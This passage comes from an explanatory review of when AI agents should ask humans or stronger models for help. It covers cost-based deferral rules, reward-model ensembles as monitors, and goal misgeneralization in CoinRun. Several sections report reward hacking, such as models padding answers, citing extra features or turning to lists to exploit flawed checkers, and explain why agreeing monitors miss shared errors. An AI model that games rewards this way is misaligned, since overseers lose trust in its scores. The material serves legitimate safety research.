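| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because it made better predictions but also escalated less.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of asking. The trained model always made the lower-cost choice on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. When the costs were described in different words, its lowest score was 98.3%.

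When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tried. Training had taught the model to use a probability but not to produce one reliably, so it did the arithmetic correctly with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The guess hardly mattered when an error counted as fifty times worse than a question. When an error counted as only four times worse, the threshold was very close to the invented numbers, and only 48% to 68% of the model's choices were correct.

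### When the helper may be wrong too

So far the human has always been right. If the helper is right on a given case with probability q, asking costs c_l + (1 − q)c_w, and the agent should ask when

$$p < q - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

Suppose an agent has two tickets, and again an error costs $20 and a question costs $5. The first ticket depends on an ambiguous contract, which the agent has a 55% chance of getting right and its colleague 60%. Acting would cost $9 on average, and asking would cost $13. The second concerns a discount that the colleague knows well, and the chances are 70% for the agent and 98% for the colleague. Acting would cost $6 on average, and asking would cost $5.40. The agent should therefore act alone on the ticket it is less sure about and ask about the other. If the company could leave the first customer's plan unchanged at a cost of $7, abstaining on that ticket would be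 better than either acting or asking.

An agent that defers wherever it is most uncertain would get both tickets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train a model that also takes the expert into account. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and uses past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training raises the probability of the correct answer in every case, and also raises the probability of deferring in cases where the expert was right. When the expert's errors are as harmful as the model's and asking has no downside, the best possible model defers exactly when it is no more likely than the expert to be right.

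A simpler approach is to train the model by itself, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and let the more confident one decide. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this also leads to the right rule. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails for a limited model. In their example, the expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups may do badly on each, but if it learns to predict and defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialize in the smaller one.

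### Tasks with many steps

Most agents make a series of decisions, and a confidence threshold applied to each one can miss the risk to the whole task. If a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only about 67% of the time. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence in the next step is below 75% would never ask, even though its chance of completing the task starts below that threshold.

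Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success doesn't always give the probability that they all succeed, because errors are often related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. But the chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

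An agent can also postpone its question, which makes deferral a stopping problem in which the agent either hands over the task at each step or continues and may learn more. Say the support agent is 70% sure of a plan change. Acting costs $6 on average and asking costs $5, so under the simple rule it should ask. But for 50 cents, the agent could first read the account history, which is equally likely to raise its confidence to 95% or lower it to 45%. At 95% it would act, at an expected cost of $1, and at 45% it would ask, at a cost of $5. Reading first therefore costs $3.50 on average, which is $1.50 less than asking immediately. The agent's confidence will still average 70% after it reads the history, but it will ask its colleague only when its confidence has dropped.

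Now suppose the agent can learn more only by switching the plan and seeing what breaks, and it cannot restore the old plan. Getting that evidence means accepting the 30% risk of a $20 error, so the agent should ask before switching.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the best stopping rule for a small model that can pass a question to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. In a 40-step simulation, the larger model was right 90% of the time and consulting it carried a penalty of 0.15 of an error. At the last step, the small model should therefore hand over if its confidence is below 0.90 − 0.15 = 75%. At earlier steps, the best threshold was only 2% to 8%, because one more step added little penalty and brought new evidence. A rule that ignored this evidence handed over 62% of questions at the first step. It was less accurate than the best rule (93.4% against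 96.0%) and incurred a higher penalty. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the best rule was to hand over almost at once.

Waiting is safe in this simulation because the small model only writes text, and nothing happens until it finishes. Lin and colleagues point out that an irreversible action can remove the options a helper would have used, so a warning must be early as well as accurate.

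It seems hard to tell early in a task whether an agent will fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested several measures of uncertainty on five models doing long web-research tasks. They report AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence that agents stated at the last step scored 0.85. No measure scored above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor guide to the final answer. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which works for research but not when an agent has already done something it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's records.

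A deployer can avoid relying on early confidence by requiring approval for certain kinds of action. The support agent could read accounts and draft changes freely but need a colleague's consent to delete anything, however sure it is. Lin and colleagues describe such restrictions as a complement to confidence estimates, since even coarse risk categories can limit the worst harm when the estimates are wrong. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can ask for help on a shrinking fraction of steps and still learn to perform well in a world with irreversible errors, if it has a mentor to ask and can apply what it learns to similar situations.

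The case for asking a human also changes during a task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each agent lacks some piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the human. If the records contain it half the time, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the chance falls to 10%, and asking looks better. An agent with other work may be better off asking sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits. But its question may delay another agent's, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

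Even an accurate prediction of failure may not justify stepping in. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a critic model watch agents and interrupt when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Let r be the share of failing runs that interruptions rescue and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. If the agent fails with probability f, interrupting helps only when f·r exceeds (1 − f)·d, or

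$$f > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

The critic predicted failures well (AUROC 0.94), yet on a question-answering benchmark every form of interruption lowered one agent's success rate by 25 to 30 points. In a pilot with another agent on simulated household tasks, interruptions rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and ruined about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, interruptions help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and interruptions helped slightly. Handing the whole decision to a competent human should ruin fewer good runs than a critic's warning does, but the human also has to take over a half-finished task.

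### Passing single steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested an agent that can defer to a larger model during a task. At each step, a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then measures how uncertain the small model was about the words of that action, for example by averaging their negative log probabilities. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The researchers used 100 practice episodes to set the threshold so that the large model would choose about five actions per episode.

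Uncertainty about the action was a better guide to whether a step was useful than uncertainty about the reasoning before it. The researchers compared three measures of uncertainty on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labeled as useful or not. The best measure for actions reached an AUROC of 0.71 on them but only 0.60 on the reasoning. Another reached 0.70 on actions and 0.68 on the reasoning, the highest reasoning score of the three.

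On 400 household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone. When it passed uncertain steps to GPT-5.2, it succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. The combined system made about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 as GPT-5.2 alone required, and cost about $16 instead of $45. In MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key and open a door, deferral raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

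Much of the gain came simply from using the larger model. Passing randomly chosen steps to GPT-5.2 raised success in ALFWorld to 77.0%, and choosing the uncertain steps instead added about four points. The calls also came mostly late in the episodes, because the small model became more uncertain the longer it continued a bad course of action. ReDAct does not account for whether the large model would do better on that step, and its threshold comes from a budget for calls rather than from the harm an error would do. So it is more a way to save money on a capable model than a test of whether an agent knows when an error would be serious.

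### Right by whose standard?

All these rules use the probability that the agent is right, so whoever applies them has to define "right". In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's loan task, a prediction was right if it matched the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower later repaid. For the support agent, "right" should mean that the customer's problem is solved.

Suppose the agent has learned what a good reply is from a judge model that approves 97% of its replies to billing tickets, but a check after seven days would find only 60% of the problems solved. If the agent's confidence tracks the judge's approval, it will be about 97% sure and act alone, although it should ask because 60% is below the 75% threshold. Its estimate is 37 points too high, which lowers the effective threshold to 38%. Calibrating the agent on more of the judge's scores would not help, because its confidence already predicts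 those scores well but is no evidence that the customer's problem is solved.

Training can widen the gap between a checker's score and the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, using rewards from a flawed automatic checker. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, which made it easy to meet the checker's requirement that the cited features be sufficient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that a weak checker's score rose sharply while a separate panel of judges saw much less improvement. Neither experiment measured the model's confidence, but an agent that learned to predict either checker's score would have become more confident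 as the gap grew.

More sophisticated estimates of confidence have the same weakness. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predict success from a model's internal representations and do better than methods that use only its output. But such a predictor has to learn from examples of success, and if the failed reward supplied those examples, it will predict the wrong thing. Sampling several answers and trusting the most common one doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) warns that the agreement may come from a bias the model repeats. Comparing several reward models may fail in a similar way if they share an error.

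Better stopping rules cannot make up for misleading confidence. In Shaikh's simulation, giving 30% of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also asked for help less often (37% of cases, down from 47%) because these failures looked like successes.

The agent could still use the cost rule if the probability came from somewhere else. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model chose almost perfectly when the prompt included an accuracy figure. The company could supply that figure from outcome checks, such as the share of recent billing tickets that were still solved after seven days. If that share were 60%, the agent would ask, however good its reply looked to the judge. This protects only the kinds of ticket that somebody has checked, and an average for billing tickets may hide a new type of complaint that the agent nearly always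 gets wrong.

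## Can disagreement among reward models reveal a failed reward?

The support agent's confidence was misleading because it followed a single judge. The company could instead train five judges and hand a ticket to a colleague whenever the judges' scores for the reply differ widely. This would need no outcome checks and would give a warning before the reply goes out. But it works only if the judges tend to disagree about the replies they get wrong.

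### Attaching doubt to a score

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same replies. The models differ in their random starting points or their training examples. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the measure of uncertainty.

The standard deviation can mislead because the scores of reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero. Two reward models can prefer the same reply by the same margin while their scores for each reply differ by ten points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training a model that scores pairs of replies. Such a model suits a system choosing among sixteen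 drafts, but not an agent that has only one draft and nothing to compare it with.

Five full models are expensive to run, so many systems share one large model and vary only its last layers or a small set of added weights. Others run one model several times and switch off random parts of it each time. A Bayesian linear head needs no ensemble at all. The large model turns each reply into a list of numbers z, and a weighted sum of these numbers is the reward. The uncertainty is then

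$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

where the matrix H records how much the training comparisons varied in each direction. The uncertainty is large when a reply has features that hardly varied in training, much as the robot in Lavaland stayed uncertain about lava because no training map contained any.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, UARM, which predicts a range instead of a single score. Its reward model predicts quantiles, the values that a reply's score should fall below 5% of the time, 10% of the time and so on. With steps of 5%, the quantiles divide the scale into twenty ranges that should be equally likely to contain the score. For each reply in a held-out set, the researchers count how many neighboring ranges they need, starting with the narrowest block, to include the score the reply received. A perfect model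 would need about eighteen ranges to cover 90% of scores. An overconfident one might need nineteen, and the system would then use nineteen for every new reply. Those nineteen ranges may span 6.5 to 7.5 for an ordinary reply and 2 to 9 for a strange one.

This is conformal prediction, which guarantees that at least 90% of new scores fall inside their intervals if the new replies resemble the held-out ones. That 90% is an average over all replies, so the intervals could cover 95% of scores on familiar tickets and only 45% on tickets about a new product that make up a tenth of the total. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches 90% for individual replies, but only as the amount of data grows and if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones. The intervals also predict the score an annotator would record, so if annotators overvalue apologies, a narrow interval around a high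 score can be correct even though the reply deserves a lower one.

A system can also check directly whether an answer looks unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues found that their reward model picked worse answers as it had more to choose from. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. With 512 candidates, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% for the reward model alone. Predicting a random network's features worked much less well, so it matters that the check uses the reward model's own features.

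On the harder reasoning tasks, where the reward model's accuracy had fallen to 1.7%, subtracting the prediction error from the reward raised accuracy to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error raised it to 22.1%. The reward seems to have been so bad that giving it any weight lowered accuracy, and a system that only discounts a doubtful reward would have kept following it.

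*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes a similar approach and flags replies whose internal representation is a statistical outlier compared with replies from before reinforcement learning. However, a reply can look safe by this measure even when reward models disagree about it. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), the more conservatively the researchers trained a language model, the closer its answers were to the reward model's training data, but the more uncertain the ensemble was about them.

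### How well the methods compare

Most papers test one method by the policy it produces. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods directly: ensembles of final layers, ensembles of added weights, randomly switching off parts of the network, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained each on three sets of human or synthetic preferences and tested it on pairs of answers from a standard benchmark. They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two answers' estimated rewards did not overlap. Their scoring gave credit for confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones.

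The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of final layers on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the large model fixed did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to larger models' greater overconfidence. If a company upgrades its judges to a larger model, their disagreement could therefore become a less useful warning even as their scores become more accurate.

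The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which pushes a policy toward replies that the reward model overrates. Good uncertainty estimates on benchmark pairs are weak evidence that the estimates will also be good on those replies.

### From smaller updates to a decision

Nearly all of this work is meant for training. Developers use the uncertainty to penalize doubtful rewards, discard doubtful examples, or choose which comparisons people should label next. UARM, for example, makes an update weaker when the interval is wider.

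It modifies a common training method in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more frequent. In Pan and colleagues' example, the prompt is a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the average of the four answers is 9. The good answer's advantage is −0.15 and the padded one's is +1.66, so training would favor the padded answer.

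UARM treats a wide interval as a noisy measurement. It converts each interval's width into a noise variance n², and subtracts the group's average noise from the total variance to estimate the variance s² that comes from real differences. The advantage of answer i becomes

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where r is the reward and μ the group's average. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The total variance is about 44 and the average noise about 26, which leaves s² at about 18. The padded answer's weight is then 18/118, or 0.15, and its advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good answer's advantage is still about −0.22, because the padded answer's 20 points still count fully in the group's average. UARM weakens the false reward without repairing the comparison it distorted.

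Pan and colleagues tested how well narrow intervals identify reliable scores. On one dataset, the model's predictions explained 54% of the variation in recorded scores for the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, compared with 36% for a random half. The best competing method reached 53%. They did not train a policy with these weights, so their results do not yet show that UARM reduces reward hacking. They also warn that the intervals could become unreliable if new data differ severely from the held-out data.

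Mistakenly discounting a good answer does little harm in training, since there are thousands of others. A deployed system has to either send its reply or hand it to a colleague, and each unnecessary hand-off takes up that person's time. A company with a fixed policy would also have to keep the reward models running as monitors.

A deferral rule also needs failure rates, which a ranking by disagreement doesn't provide. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker computer-use agent passes difficult tasks to a stronger one. Its gates use only the order of the uncertainty scores, so it sets its thresholds to pass on a chosen share of reference tasks. If the support company did this with a share of 10%, it would hand over the most doubtful tenth of its usual tickets whether 5% or 50% of them were going to fail. To apply the cost rule, it would have to check outcomes at several levels of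 disagreement and measure how often tickets at each level fail.

Deferral also helps only if whatever takes over does better on the doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues, who still use the signal in training, therefore separate two sources of doubt. A stronger judge adds little when people disagree about which reply is better, but it can add a lot when the reward model has seen too few similar examples. They send a pair of replies to a slower reasoning model only for the second kind of doubt, and this worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random.

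The gain from using a judge's uncertainty to choose prompts for better evaluation can be modest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares ways of making that choice. Choosing prompts where the judge's top scores were close together captured 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the judge for confidence intervals and choosing the prompts with the widest ones captured 26%, and scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread did about as well.

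*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small, fast judge that sent its uncertain cases to a stronger judge, Opus. This beat sending random cases by 1.5 to 5 points, but on one benchmark the small judge had to send 80% of its cases to come within a point of Opus. A better first judge came equally close by sending 10%. The method works best when the first judge is accurate and well calibrated, so it helps least when the reward has failed badly.

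### Mistakes that every member endorses

Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that an ensemble can miss a failure entirely. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new data. Two reward models built on different base models disagreed about which of sixteen answers was best more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them, so over-optimization does show up as disagreement.

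Averaging five reward models also improved the results. When the researchers used a single reward model to pick the best of many summaries, its picks beat the unaided policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a base model, and to 90% with five that had separate base models.

But the researchers also found five reward hacks that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly. In the training data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

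The models were small by today's standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the explanation does not depend on size. Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about answers near the line between good and bad, but they disagree too little about answers unlike anything in training. A policy can learn to produce such unfamiliar answers, where the reward models all extrapolate the same slight preference. If annotators preferred slightly longer summaries, for example, every reward model may give a very long one an excellent score.

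### Shared error and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which mistakes an ensemble can reveal. After putting the judges on a common scale, they write judge j's score for a reply as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

where q is the reply's true quality, b is the judge's constant offset for that ticket, and e is an error that varies from reply to reply. The offset raises all drafts for a ticket equally, so it cannot change which one wins. In the simplest case, the error has two parts, e = c + u, where c is an error all judges share and u is the judge's own.

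Suppose there are five judges, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6. The shared part then has variance 0.6 and the individual part 0.4. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, because it is the same in every score, and divides the variance of the individual part by five:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = 0.6 + \frac{0.4}{5} = 0.68$$

The variance of the five judges' average error is 0.68, whereas it would be 0.2 if their errors were independent. Since 1/0.68 is about 1.5, averaging these five judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones. Even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to less than 1.7 independent ones, because the variance cannot fall below 0.6.

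To measure disagreement, Afrin and Shihab take the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared part moves all the scores together and drops out. If the offsets are equal, only the individual part remains:

$$E[D] = \frac{4}{5}\times 0.4 = 0.32$$

The same formulas give these values for other correlations:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Effective number of judges | Expected disagreement |
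|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

The panel of reward models that disagrees least has the least reliable average score. A company that kept replacing its reward models until they agreed would be selecting for models that make the same errors.

Within one panel, disagreement can still pick out difficult tickets, but only if some tickets confuse the judges more than others. If individual errors followed the same bell curve on every ticket, the size of the spread would not help predict how far off the average was. Even when the spread is informative, it reflects only individual errors, which contribute just 0.08 of the 0.68 variance in the example.

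Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts makes the remaining error worse. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and v is the error variance of the panel's average, then the panel overrates the winner of K drafts by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from the constant offset. For sixteen drafts and v = 0.68, this limit is 1.9 times the typical error of one judge. If the judges' errors were independent, it would be 1.1. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, even a thousand judges would lower it only to 1.8.

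Real judges seem to make many of the same errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four reward models from three families was only as informative as about 1.5 independent judges. They cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Averaging the judges' scores still helped somewhat. In a controlled comparison on grade-school mathematics, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and they overrated their choice less. More complex ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

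### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic will not solve this, because the judges' scores contain no information that separates shared error from quality. The proof takes a few lines. Pick any function h that gives each reply a number and averages zero over all replies. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

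Each judge's score is now

$$q' + b_j + e_j' = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = r_j$$

which is what it was before. Every average, spread or correlation that anyone could compute from the scores is therefore also unchanged. But the true quality of the replies is different, and so is the error that the judges share. Since h could be anything, the scores fit any amount of shared error. (The condition that h averages zero only keeps constant differences in the offsets, where they belong.)

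Suppose half of the support agent's replies end with a confident closing line, and all five judges score those replies 2 points higher. The line may make no difference, in which case the judges overrate it. Or customers who read it may follow the instructions more often, making the replies 2 points better. The two cases differ only in whether the 2 points are judge error or real quality, so the scores are identical in both, and would be even with a million tickets or a hundred judges. Telling the cases apart requires assumptions about the form of the judges' errors or evidence from outside the panel.

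Disagreement among reward models can reveal some reward failures but not others. When a new product brings unfamiliar complaints, reward models with different starting points may extrapolate differently, and their scores spread out. If the annotators overvalued apologies, every model trained on their choices will score apologies too highly. If the company now wants a human to settle billing disputes, all five models will still give the agent high scores for settling them itself. In goal misgeneralization, the reward models may be accurate, and the warning would be a low score rather than a spread.

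Handing over the tickets with the most disagreement can leave a misleading remainder, in which the judges agree about most of the failures. Suppose that 20 of 100 replies are bad, ten because of individual errors and ten because of a shared one, and that the company hands over the 20 with the widest spread. This might catch eight of the failures from individual errors. If the shared error is unrelated to the spread, it will also catch about two of the failures from the shared error, as random selection would. The failure rate falls from 20% to 12.5% among the 80 remaining replies, which is a real improvement. But eight of the ten remaining failures come from the shared error, and lowering the disagreement threshold further will find them no faster than chance.

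### Anchors outside the panel

To measure the errors the judges share, the company needs a measure of quality from outside the panel. For example, it could check after seven days whether the problem was solved and compare the results with the judges' scores.

Anchors can be wrong too. Suppose a reply solved the customer's problem, but the check records a failure because the customer wrote again about something else. All five judges then appear to have overrated the reply. The anchor's value is q + η, where η is its error, so judge j's error appears to be e − η. The same −η enters every judge's measured error, so it looks like an error the judges share. If the anchor's error is independent of the judges' errors and has variance 0.5, the variance of the panel's average error appears to be 0.68 + 0.5 = 1.18. The disagreement among the judges stays at 0.32, so it doesn't reveal the anchor's error.

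Afrin and Shihab's remedy is a second anchor, such as a phone call to the same customers. The company measures the panel's average error once against each anchor and computes the covariance of the two results, which shows how far they rise and fall together. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they cancel out:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = 0.68$$

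In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, estimates from a single anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor became noisier. With two anchors, they stayed at about 0.62.

The anchors need to be independent. If both made the same mistake as the judges, such as overvaluing confident closing lines because they were also language models, the shared error would cancel out of the comparison. The covariance would be only 0.08, and the panel would look about eight times more reliable than it is. Two anchors that work in different ways, such as a software test and a human's judgment, are more credible than two similar models.

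Even reward models from different families may be unreliable reference points. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of their panels. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

Good anchors may also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to guarantee a limit on how far a panel could overrate the answer it picked, using correct answers to mathematics problems as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit they could guarantee was never tighter than the one already set by the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. The result would also describe a whole class of tickets, so the company could learn from it how little to trust the judges' agreement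 on billing questions, but not which of today's unanimous scores is wrong.

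## Do agents ask for help or feedback in time?

The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, so the company might hope the agent will recognize an unfamiliar situation itself and ask for help before it acts. Researchers have studied this in the video game CoinRun, where they can deliberately teach an agent the wrong goal and record when it asks for help.

### An agent that runs past the coin

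In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, running right earned the same points as fetching the coin and seems to have been easier to learn.

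Langosco and colleagues also studied the agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked at the wall. The agent had learned to move right, even though its critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall. A monitor watching the critic for a drop in expected reward would have given no warning as the agent passed the coin.

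In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent does better if it can ask for help. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played the random levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

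The researchers began with five triggers based on the weak agent's action probabilities, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do. The agent asked for help when its most likely action or the action it had sampled had a low probability, when the raw network score behind either probability was low, or when the entropy was high, meaning that the probabilities were spread over many actions. The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the values seen in training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its top probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

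All five triggers for asking for help improved the agent's performance, even when it asked rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the difference from training. A customer support agent that behaved the same way would escalate a ticket only after it had sent its reply and the customer had complained.

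Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. But the level not ending would be enough to explain the questions, since every successful training run had ended at that wall. The agent also seems to have hardly registered the change, because overall it was about as sure of its actions as it had been in training. A threshold at the 20th percentile produced questions on very close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the same held for other percentiles.

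### Asking at random

Because the agent's uncertainty rose too late, Trinh and colleagues looked for anomalies in its observations. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and flags inputs that land far from the center. On the raw game image, it did only slightly better than the action-based triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better on the weak agent's internal features, taken from the layer just before its output.

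The researchers then compared all these methods with an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the five action-based triggers and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

Asking at random helps because some of the questions come early. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the agent spends ten of them near the coin. If it asks on a random 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of asking at least once during those ten. If it asks only at the wall, the chance is zero. The better anomaly detector may have benefited in the same way. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

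An agent that does better with help may still be unable to tell when it needs help. As with ReDAct, the trigger for asking should be credited only with the improvement over asking the same number of questions at random.

### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate policy to decide at each step whether the weak agent or the expert would act. They trained it on the random-coin levels themselves, which would be unrealistic in a real deployment. One version received the game image, and another received only the weak agent's internal features. Both did far better than every trigger and better than the expert acting alone.

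The version with the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The version with the internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This version mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins were, which was a good strategy for a policy that could not detect coins.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. During training, an agent that always ran right did not need to recognize coins, so its network may never have learned to. If that is correct, no statistic computed from its internal state can reveal that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, because a policy may fail to use information that is present but hard to extract. However, the conclusion is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the critic's estimates also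 did not depend on the coin.

A support agent could have the same blind spot. If every billing ticket in training came from a private customer, the agent may never have learned to notice whether an account belongs to a business. It could then apply the wrong contract terms with full confidence. A cost threshold would not help, because the agent's estimate would be the same for a business account as for a private one.

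### Tests in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests the question more broadly, with 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. A novice agent first masters its training tasks without the expert. It then faces unfamiliar tasks and must decide at each step whether to act itself or let the expert act. The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert takes, and the researchers averaged the results over a range of penalties.

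No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the novice's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but the better version of Deep SVDD had outperformed them in the CoinRun study, so neither kind of trigger seems reliably superior.

The result about internal features held up better. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained with access to the deployment tasks did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

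The researchers also devised a way to choose a trigger before deployment. A deliberately undertrained agent stands in for the novice and the real novice stands in for the expert while the two rehearse on the training tasks. Developers then pick the trigger and threshold that work best in the rehearsal. In most environments, replacing the rehearsal with a perfect forecast of each trigger's performance brought little improvement. Results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments when a policy trained on the deployment tasks replaced the simple triggers. The main weakness was therefore the triggers, rather than the method of choosing among them. The rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do after deployment, and the researchers left out environments where they could not imitate that drop in performance.

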